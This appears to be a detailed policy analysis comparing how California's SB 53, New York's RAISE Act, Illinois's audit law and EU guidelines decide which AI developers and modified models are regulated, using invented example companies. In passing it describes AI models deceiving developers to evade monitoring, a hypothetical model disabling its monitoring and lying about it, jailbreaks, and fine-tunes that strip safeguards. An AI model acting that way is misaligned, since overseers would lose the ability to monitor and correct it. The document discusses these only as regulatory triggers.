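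Outsourcing is harder to deal with. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written while that bill was pending, warns that thresholds based on company size can favour large buyers who pay smaller, exempt firms to do the regulated work. Common-control tests don't help if the two firms are independent. Under the sample wording, the buyer's payments might count as its own research spending, so the law could cover the company that paid for the model but not the one that trained it and holds the weights.

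A company could also relabel its spending. The sample definition depends on the aim of the research, and the same engineers and chips may serve both a general model and a narrow product. A developer that spends $5 billion would find it hard to hide $4 billion this way, but one that spends $1.1 billion might get under the limit.

Companies near a threshold may also avoid growing past it. *More on SB 53* compares this with France's rules for firms with fifty employees, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports similar worries about a "regulatory cliff". The incentive to stay below the threshold would be small if the law required only a few reports, and much larger if it required something like a nuclear licence.

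### Dangerous models from smaller developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more about the objection that their approach could cover too little. Dangerous abilities may spread until models well behind the frontier can help many people make biological weapons. A law that covers only the largest spenders would then miss much of the danger.

Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. If a manageable number of smaller firms made the risky models, legislators could write a second company-based law for them. If the models were widespread, governments might consider strict limits on who could use or possess them. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such limits would seriously threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international coordination. They are more confident about investing in defences, such as infrastructure that can withstand AI-assisted attacks, and expect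 frontier models to help with this.

They argue that special rules for the largest developers would still be needed in such a world, because the most capable systems would pose new risks and society would need to understand them early. That seems right, but it means company-based regulation only partly solves the small-model problem, because it covers small models from large developers but not those from small developers.

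The Chinese company DeepSeek shows why this matters. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), its latest models at the time fell below SB 53's compute threshold, although US government tests indicated that they were far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Weak safeguards would make such a model easier to misuse if it gained a dangerous ability, though they don't show that it could cause a catastrophe.

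The newsletter post makes the same objection to SB 53's exemption for companies with lower revenue. If lawmakers worry about what a model can do, a startup's model is no safer than a large company's model with the same abilities. Research spending is a better measure than revenue because it at least reflects work on building AI, but the objection still applies to a developer that builds a dangerous model cheaply.

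### What the California report objects to

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts for advice on frontier AI. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) on 17 June, about three weeks before Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper. The report compares four kinds of threshold and gives an example of each from another area of law.

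| Kind of threshold | Possible measure for AI | Example from other law |
|---|---|---|
| Developer-level | Number of employees | Businesses with at most 10 employees are partly exempt from keeping records of workplace injuries |
| Cost-level | Training compute | Factories that emit more than a set tonnage of pollutants need a permit |
| Model-level | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead |
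| Impact-level | Number of commercial users | Online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have extra duties |

Bommasani and colleagues call generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable given the current AI landscape". One reason is that small organisations can build influential and potentially risky models, as DeepSeek did. Even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by measures such as head count. The other reason is that thresholds based on company size may cover huge firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

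This criticism stops short of rejecting Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal. Bommasani and colleagues warn against "customary" measures that ignore the specifics of the AI industry, and their discussion of thresholds doesn't consider a trigger based on AI research spending. Such a trigger would largely avoid covering firms in other industries. A supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales would be outside the law unless it spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI. *More on SB 53* cites a count of about 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million in 2024, and a spending test would presumably exclude nearly all of them. SB 53 excludes most of them too, because it also requires a company to have trained, or begun to train, a frontier model.

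The DeepSeek objection still applies, because a spending trigger misses any developer that can build a risky model for less than the limit, however carefully legislators define the spending.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing a threshold that fits the aim of the law. If the aim is to prevent misuse of a particular ability, they suggest using test results for that ability. If it is to limit large-scale disruption, they say the number and type of users may be a better guide. If it is to help startups, they say an exemption based on head count or revenue may be appropriate. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee gave helping startups as the reason for adding a revenue test to SB 53.

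They also ask when a regulator can know the figure, how easily anyone can measure it, and whether outsiders can check it. A developer can estimate compute before training, but it can test the finished model only after training and count users only after release. Planned spending can be known early, since a company sets its budget in advance. It is harder for outsiders to check, because a private company's accounts may not show how much it spent on each kind of AI. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI policy in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered, and that may have had little effect as a result. A regulator using a spending trigger would need auditors or the power to inspect accounts.

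They also advise against using training compute alone, and suggest that it may work best as a first filter that takes little effort to apply. They find risk tests and measures of impact promising, but doubt that there is enough agreement on which tests to trust, and note that the developer of an open model may not know how many people use it. They want regulators to be able to change a measure's value or replace the measure altogether.

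Maldonado goes further towards model-level thresholds. She wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to write and regularly update a definition based on dangerous abilities. Such a definition fits the purpose of frontier AI laws better than one based on spending or compute. But it would bring back the problem that developers have a reason not to look for these abilities, unless the law required testing before anyone knew which models were dangerous.

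### Four triggers and two companies

Later proposals have often combined these measures. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* suggested, as examples, cutoffs of around $100 million in annual revenue, or $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, June 2026) proposed covering developers that build models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

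The duties in the 2026 framework are close to what Ball and Ramakrishnan had in mind. Developers would have to protect their whole development environment against outsiders and insiders, and test how well they guard their algorithmic secrets. They would have to publish a report at least every six months on the risks of all the models they offer to the public, and of any substantially riskier ones they use internally. They would also have to produce a separate document when they released a model that was materially more capable in a dangerous area or had materially weaker safeguards. This avoids the need to define a "new model", though people could still disagree about what "materially" means. The framework shows that a leading developer considers such duties workable, which is some evidence in their favour, but nobody has tested them as law.

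According to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold and instead covers any entity that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model.

The details matter a great deal, as Company A from the invented case shows. It trained model M with 3×10^26 FLOP and has $200 million in revenue. Suppose it spent $400 million on AI research and development last year, including $150 million to train M. Suppose also that another company, Company D, spent $3 billion and earned $1 billion from AI, but divided its work among many models, the largest of which took 5×10^25 FLOP to train.

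| Trigger | Company A | Company D |
|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample: more than $1 billion in AI research spending | Not covered | Covered |
| Their hybrid: at least one model with 10^26 FLOP | Covered | Not covered |
| Anthropic's 2026 framework | Not covered | Covered |
| Michigan's bill | Covered | Covered |

The sample trigger misses Company A even though M is the largest model in the example. If M could help someone attack a power grid, A's modest budget would not reduce that danger. The hybrid covers A but misses D, whose many models, research secrets and large staff create the kind of company-wide risk that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe.

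Michigan's lower limits cover both companies, but also many smaller developers. Legislators could also cover both by applying the law to any developer that passes either the compute threshold or the $1 billion spending limit. Company A would then have the same duties as companies many times its size, unless the law made some duties lighter for smaller developers.

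## How SB 53 and the RAISE Act combine model thresholds with developer duties

Ball and Ramakrishnan called a law that is triggered by a company's models but places duties on the whole company a sensible intermediate step. Three states now have similar laws. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York rewrote its RAISE Act along the same lines in March 2026, and Illinois followed in July. All three laws cover a company once it trains a very large model, and the company's revenue determines how many duties it has.

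### From foundation model to large developer

SB 53 gets from a model to a company in four definitions, which AGORA reproduces in full:

- A *foundation model* is an AI model that learns from a wide range of data, is meant to produce general rather than specialised output, and can be adapted to many different tasks.
- A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations.
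- A *frontier developer* is a person or company that has trained a frontier model, or has started a training run that it intends to take that far.
- A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

A company that doesn't meet the test at one step isn't covered by the later ones. Software trained only to predict protein shapes probably isn't a foundation model, however much compute its training used, because it wasn't designed for general output. Company D from the previous section spent $3 billion on AI research, but SB 53 gives it no duties because its largest model took 5×10^25 FLOP to train, which is below the threshold. Company B has none either, because it built its hiring tool on someone else's model.

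A developer's affiliates are the companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. A small laboratory with no sales of its own can therefore be a large frontier developer if it belongs to a large corporate group. The revenue of an outside investor, even one that has put in billions of dollars, doesn't count unless the investor controls the laboratory.

Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a frontier model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

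Under these conditions, if a model ran thousands of separate scams that together cost people $2 billion, a court might find that no single incident was large enough to qualify. A fall in a company's share price also doesn't count as property damage.

### The company writes its own safety rules

Large frontier developers' main duty is to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", and to review it at least once a year. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the company considers a model's abilities dangerous, the precautions it then takes, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights, and the internal governance that makes sure staff carry all this out.

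SB 53 leaves each developer to choose its own thresholds and precautions, and the state can then penalise it for breaking its own rules. This partly addresses Senator Wiener's earlier complaint that voluntary commitments are unenforceable, since a promise in a developer's framework becomes a legal duty.

But a company that promises very little in its framework has few commitments it could violate. It can also weaken the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This requirement probably deters some changes, because competitors, journalists and the company's own staff will read the justification. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), points out that it doesn't guarantee that any framework is good enough.

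The framework is also narrower than the company-wide duties Ball and Ramakrishnan had in mind, because it applies only to the developer's frontier models. Its security rules must cover unreleased weights, but they don't have to cover a secret training method that could produce many future models. In their example, a capable agent consults a weaker model with dangerous biological data. The weaker model could be outside the framework because it was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The company would still have to consider the agent's risks, and a careful company would presumably look at what the agent could consult.

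Large frontier developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

### A report for each new model

Other duties apply to each model release. A frontier developer of any size must publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report contains the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company.

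Large frontier developers must also include safety information in their reports, summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and anything else they did to follow their framework. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes these summaries as part of every frontier developer's report, but the statute requires them only from large developers.

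The extra work may be small, since a company can put the information in the system card or model card it would publish anyway. The company may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security if published, but it must describe the kind of material it redacted and keep the full text for five years.

### Which incidents the state hears about

Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

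- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk.

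The deception category is the only one that doesn't require actual harm, so reports under it can warn the state before harm occurs. The treatment of stolen weights is much weaker. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the theft would not be a critical safety incident. To limit the damage, the state needs to hear about a theft before the thieves use the model. SB 1047 would have required the developer to report the theft within 72 hours.

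Members of the public can report incidents too. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but from 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary without company names.

SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers of any size from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. Large frontier developers also must not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The prohibition does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

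### Protection for employees

Incident reports depend on the company recognising an incident and admitting it. Whistleblower rules give the state another source of information. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the danger or breach exists.

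An employee who sues must first show that their disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give employees who use it monthly updates, and share reports every quarter with directors and officers, except those the employee has accused.

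SB 53's whistleblower rules cover some risks that the rest of the statute misses, because their definition of catastrophic risk applies to any *foundation* model, without the compute threshold. An employee of a frontier developer could therefore report the weaker model with the biological data, even though the developer's framework need not mention it. In this respect, the whistleblower chapter is the part of SB 53 that most resembles regulation of the company as a whole.

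The weakness of SB 53's whistleblower protections is that they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who noticed a problem while working on the company's payment software would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### Penalties for large developers only

The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a large frontier developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. For a company just over the revenue threshold, that maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue, while the EU can impose fines of up to 3% of turnover.

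SB 53 imposes duties on smaller frontier developers but sets no civil penalty for them. A company with $300 million in revenue that trained a frontier model and hid a critical safety incident would have broken the law, but the penalty section would not apply to it. The Attorney General might try using California's general law against unlawful business practices, which SB 53 neither mentions nor clearly rules out. Employees can still sue if such a company retaliates against them.

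### How New York rewrote the RAISE Act

New York initially used a different test. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 covered "large developers". According to the definition reproduced by Counsel Stack, these were companies that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), a frontier model normally had to be trained with more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, but distilled models could qualify under a separate test.

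Governor Hochul signed this version in December 2025 only after lawmakers agreed to amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment removed both cost tests. A frontier model is now a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the heavier duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in group revenue, as in California. The amended law also uses California's definition of a frontier developer, which covers companies that have only begun a training run.

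Replacing the spending test with a revenue test brings in some developers and drops others. Suppose a startup has spent $2 billion on frontier training runs and earns $400 million a year. The June 2025 bill would have treated it as a large developer, but the current law doesn't. Now suppose the price of computing falls from the $1 per 10^18 operations used earlier to 50 cents, and a company with $5 billion in revenue trains one model with 1.2×10^26 operations, at a cost of $60 million. The current law covers this company, but the June 2025 bill would not have covered it.

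The new test will therefore remain more reliable as computing gets cheaper, but it measures less accurately a company that spends heavily before it sells anything.

Besides changing the revenue test, the amendment replaced the bill's "safety and security protocol" with California's framework and added California's transparency reports. It cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. It also removed a yearly independent audit, special protection for whistleblowers, and a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

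New York gave up most of the provisions that had made the RAISE Act stricter than California's SB 53, and what remains is largely a disclosure law. Companies benefit because they can use one set of documents for both states. The few remaining differences concern how quickly companies must report incidents to the state and who handles those incidents.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes New York's law as having a $100 million compute-cost test and a threshold of 100 people harmed, but both come from the older version, which the amendment had replaced a few months earlier.

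### Seventy-two hours or fifteen days

New York uses the same four kinds of critical safety incident as California, but it gives a frontier developer 72 hours to report one, while California gives 15 days. Under the amendment text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. California's 15 days start on "discovering" the incident.

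Suppose engineers find logs on a Monday morning that appear to show a frontier model switching off its monitoring and lying about it. If the logs support a reasonable belief that this happened, the company must report it to New York's office by Thursday morning. Its report to California isn't due until the Tuesday two weeks later, and a cautious lawyer might argue for a later deadline because the logs were ambiguous and the company hadn't yet "discovered" anything on the first Monday.

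A short deadline produces worse reports, since the company may not yet know what caused the incident. New York addresses this by letting developers amend a report when they learn more. Early reports let the state warn others sooner, and New York's 72-hour limit seems reasonable for an incident that could recur at another company. A developer covered by both laws will probably work to New York's deadline and send California much the same report.

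### New York's new office

California gave most of the work under SB 53 to its emergency services agency. New York's original bill did something similar, but the amendment creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. That choice fits Ball and Ramakrishnan's comparison of AI developers to banks. Cooley notes that the department already has experience with cyber incident reports from the companies it oversees.

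The office will get its basic information from the disclosure statements that large frontier developers must file. A statement contains the company's names, addresses and three points of contact. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the past five years. A publicly traded company only has to list owners of 50% or more. The company renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the details change or ownership of the model passes to someone else.

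Ownership information would help the office check whether a company meets the revenue test, which depends on who controls whom. But only large companies have to file, so a company that wrongly considers itself small won't appear in the records. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, on top of any fees it owes. Large frontier developers share the cost of the office through these fees.

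The office can also write rules, including further reporting requirements, while California's agency has less power to do so. This may prove to be the most important difference between the two laws. If the office finds the reports too vague, it can demand more detail without waiting for the legislature, though it can't use this power to change the $500 million threshold in the statute.

The RAISE Act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that in practice the state laws cover any major frontier developer in the world, since people in those states can use its models. A developer that trained and used a model entirely outside New York could remain outside the state's law until it let New Yorkers use the model. As of 10 November 2026,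 Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) still listed 1 January 2027 as the law's effective date.

### Illinois adds an audit

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Its definitions and most of its duties follow California's SB 53, while its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and its disclosure statements follow New York's RAISE Act. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers, which neither of the other two states requires, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

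The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must employ or hire people who understand the safety of frontier models. It can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on the premises and may restrict note-taking.

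The auditor then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency, and explains any material departures. The auditor also assesses internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

An audit like this can catch a company that publishes an impressive framework and ignores it, which a regulator reading only the company's own documents might never discover. The audit also examines the organisation, where several of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples of failure begin. But the auditor largely judges the company against the company's own framework. If a developer set its threshold for dangerous biological abilities far too high, an auditor could truthfully report full compliance.

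An earlier version of California's SB 53 would also have required audits from 2030, according to the legislative summaries in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), but lawmakers dropped the requirement before the bill passed.

The table compares the main terms of the three laws and of New York's original bill.

| | New York, June 2025 | New York, amended | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model test | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
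| Company test for the heavier duties | Over $100 million spent on compute for frontier models | Over $500 million in group revenue | Over $500 million in group revenue | Over $500 million in group revenue |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No | No | From 2028 |
| Special whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
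| Takes effect | Replaced in March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027, with the framework and audit duties a year later |

### Company A earns too little to be large

Company A trained its model M with 3×10^26 FLOP, three times the threshold, at a cost of $150 million. It has $200 million in revenue and no affiliates. It is therefore a frontier developer in all three states, but not a large frontier developer.

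| Duty | Does Company A have it? |
|---|---|
| Basic transparency report when it releases M | Yes |
| Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments in that report | No |
| Published safety framework | No |
| Report of critical safety incidents | Yes |
| No misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | No |
| No retaliation against covered employees | Yes, in California and Illinois |
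| Anonymous internal reporting channel | No |
| Disclosure statement and fee in New York and Illinois | No |
| Yearly audit in Illinois | No |
| Civil penalties for breaking these laws | No |

A would be exempt from the duties that would make it look for danger. SB 53 would let A release M with a page listing its release date, languages and intended uses, without testing whether M could help someone make a biological weapon. A would have to report a critical safety incident, but without a framework it might have no system for noticing one, and it would face no civil penalty under the statute for failing to report it.

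Under New York's June 2025 bill, A would have been a large developer, because M passed both the compute and the cost test and A's $150 million exceeded the bill's $100 million threshold for total compute spending. A would have needed a safety protocol and a yearly audit, and could have faced a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation. The amendment moved A from the group with the heaviest duties to the group with the lightest, though M had not changed.

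In SB 53's findings, California's legislature includes the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but acknowledges that such companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need another law. That aim is a fair reason to exempt a company whose models are well behind the frontier, but it doesn't fit A, which is at the frontier by the law's own measure despite its small revenue.

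Cost is also a weak reason for the exemption. A company that can pay $150 million for one training run can probably afford to write a framework and test the model. The exemption makes more sense for audits, filings and regular summaries, which need permanent staff, than for a basic assessment of whether a new model is dangerous.

The revenue test also takes effect late, because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year. If A's sales rise from $200 million in 2027 to $900 million in 2028, A becomes a large frontier developer only in January 2029, and in Illinois it has another 90 days before it must hire an auditor. M could have millions of users by then.

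### A laboratory with funding and no product

A revenue threshold can miss a well-funded developer that has no product on sale, such as Safe Superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded the company with two others in 2024, and they said its first product would be a safe superintelligence. By spring 2025 it had reportedly raised about $3 billion, six times the annual revenue threshold for a large frontier developer, but had nothing on sale.

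The laboratory's training compute isn't public, so it's unclear whether it has trained, or begun training, a frontier model. If it hasn't, none of the three laws applies to it. If it has, and still has little revenue, it would be a frontier developer with fewer practical duties than Company A. Company A has to publish a transparency report because it sells access to M, but the laboratory would have no report to publish as long as it releases nothing. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, in California and Illinois, not retaliate against whistleblowers. It would not have to provide any state with a framework or a risk assessment.

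A company that openly plans to build superintelligence should arguably face the most scrutiny under a law aimed at catastrophic risk. Under the revenue test, it faces less than a company with a popular chatbot. Safe Superintelligence may well have better internal rules than the law would require, but nobody outside the company would have a legal right to know whether it does.

A test based on spending or funding would largely close the gap, and SB 53 even suggests one. By 1 January 2027 and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether "large frontier developer" applies to "well-resourced frontier developers", which in the ordinary sense would include a laboratory with $3 billion in the bank. It must also consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders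 can check. A funding test meets both criteria fairly well when investors announce the funding.

The department can only recommend changes to the definitions. Future of Privacy Forum notes that earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General make them, but the final law requires a vote of the legislature. A startup could easily go through a generation of models before that happens.

### What a federal law might replace

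Federal legislation could change this. Cooley reports that by March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws, and Levi and colleagues write that Illinois passed its law despite strong opposition from the Trump administration. According to ARI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for a federal law. Anthropic's combines a compute threshold with a test of AI revenue or research spending, so it also uses a model threshold and places the duties on the developer.

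ARI's proposal also places duties on developers based on the models they train, but it drops the revenue test. It would cover a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and has spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. Company A would be covered for the year in which it trained M. Safe Superintelligence would also be covered if it met both conditions, regardless of its revenue. ARI wants the regulator to review the compute threshold at fixed intervals and eventually adopt a definition based on capabilities.

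The spending test can also stop covering a developer that still has a frontier model. If A spent only $60 million on training the following year, it would no longer meet the $100 million test, although it would still hold M's weights and might still be selling access. A law could fix this by covering a developer for as long as it operates a frontier model.

ARI's proposal would impose duties well beyond those in the state laws. The government would set minimum standards for frameworks, so a company could no longer choose thresholds that were far too high. A permanent team of examiners would check each developer's practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks, and other officials would test the models. Covered developers would also file confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated their own AI research.

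In an emergency, senior officials could halt a model's development or use, or recall a released model. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The plan would place routine duties on the developer, but its strongest remedy, the emergency order, would apply to the model.

ARI would let compliance with the federal law satisfy a state requirement only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and was at least as protective. States could still set stricter rules, and the federal law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

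California and New York already let their agencies accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of state incident reporting, though New York also requires copies of the reports. Illinois allows a federal law to substitute for its whole Act, but only if that law requires independent third-party audits.

This could cause a dispute under ARI's plan. ARI thinks there are too few capable private auditors today, so government examiners would do all the work at first. Illinois might say that an examination by federal officials isn't a third-party audit and keep its own requirement. A developer would argue, with good reason, that government examiners are at least as protective as an auditor the company chooses and pays. ARI would later allow private auditors, but it would pass their fees through a fund run by the regulator, limit how much of their income could come from one developer,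 and make them rotate. Illinois's audit rules include none of these safeguards.

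## When a changed or copied model counts as a new one

A law that gives someone duties for a model needs a rule on how much the model can change before it counts as a new one. Suppose a law requires Company A to test its model M before release. A tests M in January, trains it further on medical texts in March, and trains it to use a web browser in May. By then, the January results apply to a version of M that A no longer sells. The law also needs to specify who is responsible for a change. If Company C fine-tunes M, nobody may have tested the new version, because A tested only the original.

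The EU, California and New York answer these questions differently, as two models from the invented case show. C's fine-tuned version of M took 4×10^25 FLOP and cost $12 million. S, the smaller model that A distilled from M, took 10^24 FLOP and cost $6 million.

### A developer's own updates

Under the broad reading in the European Commission's guidelines, a model has a single lifecycle, which covers everything its provider does to it, or pays someone else to do, after its large pre-training run starts, including after release. Provider A's March and May versions would therefore still count as model M. A would have to update M's documentation and keep assessing its risks, more thoroughly at regular intervals and before key decisions.

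Compute also adds up over a model's lifecycle. If a provider pre-trains a model with 8×10^24 FLOP and a year later adds 3×10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1×10^25 FLOP. The model is then presumed to have systemic risk, although neither stage would have reached the threshold alone.

The broad reading has the side effect of helping providers, because the August 2027 deadline for models released before August 2025 then covers a model's whole lifecycle. A provider that builds a much stronger version of a 2024 base model in 2026 can apparently still use the 2027 deadline.

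The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), by contrast, requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model but doesn't define the term. Large frontier developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. A company that wants to publish fewer risk assessments therefore has a reason to set a high threshold, but outsiders can read and criticise its definition.

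Company A is a frontier developer but too small to need a framework, so it would have to report on a substantially modified M without having to state what it counts as a substantial modification. This matters less than it might, because A's report would contain only basic facts.

New York's amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) copies this arrangement, except that the state's regulator could probably use its rulemaking power to supply a definition.

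### The EU's one-third rule

The lifecycle rule applies only to the original provider and anyone acting on its behalf. Under the European Commission's guidelines, any other company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines treat using more than a third of the original model's training compute for the modification as a sign of such a change. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that this test never turns the original provider's own update into a new model.

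M took 3×10^26 FLOP, so a third is 10^26. C's 4×10^25 is about 13% of M's total, and C does not become a provider.

The Commission chose a fraction because the compute needed for a given modification grows with the size of the model. Training on a fixed amount of new text takes about ten times as much compute if the model has ten times as many parameters. A company that adapted a very large model to legal documents would therefore exceed a fixed limit, while one that did the same to a small model would not.

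But when the original model is very large, the fraction allows very large modifications. A company could spend 9×10^25 FLOP on modifying M without becoming a provider. That is nine times the amount at which a model trained from scratch is presumed to have systemic risk. The guidelines also don't explain how to treat a chain of modifications. If three companies in turn each add 9×10^25 FLOP, the last version has had 90% more training compute than M, but none of the three has reached the threshold.

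The European Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how modifications above the one-third compute threshold will change the systemic risk. This implies that A should foresee the effects of smaller modifications when it assesses M. That seems fair for many fine-tunes, since A can try similar changes itself, but less so when another company trains M on specialised data A has never seen. Compute is also a weak measure of this kind of risk, because very little training may be enough to make a model stop refusing dangerous requests.

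The threshold of one third is "indicative", so the European Commission has some freedom to depart from it when deciding whether a model has changed significantly. The Commission's *General FAQ* sounds firmer, saying that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they pass one third. A company that made a small but dangerous change would probably rely on that sentence.

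### What C knows, and who holds the weights

If A hasn't told C how much compute went into M, and C can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a different limit. For a model with systemic risk, that limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3×10^24. C's modification used twelve times that much compute.

C would then be the provider of a model with systemic risk. C's documentation, copyright policy and training summary would cover only the modification and the data used for it, but its safety duties would not be limited to the modification.

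The fallback exists because C needs a number to work with. But if A keeps its figure secret, C can end up with heavy duties for a change that would otherwise bring none. C should ask A for the figure before starting the change, though A has little reason to answer unless it wants C's business.

A third possibility is that the law treats C's modification as A's. Many developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service, where the customer supplies the data and the developer's computers adjust the weights. In a footnote, the Commission suggests that control over the weights may be important in deciding who made the change. If A kept control of the weights, C's version could count as A's later work on M, and A would be responsible for it. That seems right, because A could inspect C's data and test the modified model or switch it off.

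### SB 1047's fixed figures

California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have given C the heaviest duties. The Legislature's final text treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. C meets both conditions, so it would have had all of a developer's duties, some of which applied before fine-tuning began.

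An earlier amendment would have spared C. Thezvi's blog post *SB 1047 Is Weakened* quotes a version of the bill in which a fine-tuned model stopped being a derivative of the original once the fine-tuning used more than 25% of the original compute. For M, that threshold would have been 7.5×10^25 operations, almost twice what C used.

SB 1047's limit was a fixed amount of compute, so it was a smaller share of the original compute for larger models. It was about 30% for a model just over 10^26 operations, close to the EU's third, but 10% for M and would have been 3% for a model trained with 10^27 operations. The state agency could have raised the limit each year from 2027, but a single figure would still have applied to models of very different sizes.

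A modified model below the limit could be a "covered model derivative", for which the original developer kept much of the responsibility. The category included unmodified copies, copies with changes other than fine-tuning, copies combined with other software, and some fine-tuned copies. A would have had to take reasonable care that M's derivatives did not pose unreasonable risks, but to report safety incidents only for derivatives it controlled.

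The clause on fine-tuned copies seems to contain a mistake. It covered copies whose fine-tuning used no more than 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, a $50,000 fine-tune that removed M's safeguards was neither a new covered model nor a fine-tuned derivative. C paid 30 cents per 10^18 operations, or $9 million for 3×10^25, so at that price no fine-tuned copy could have met both conditions.

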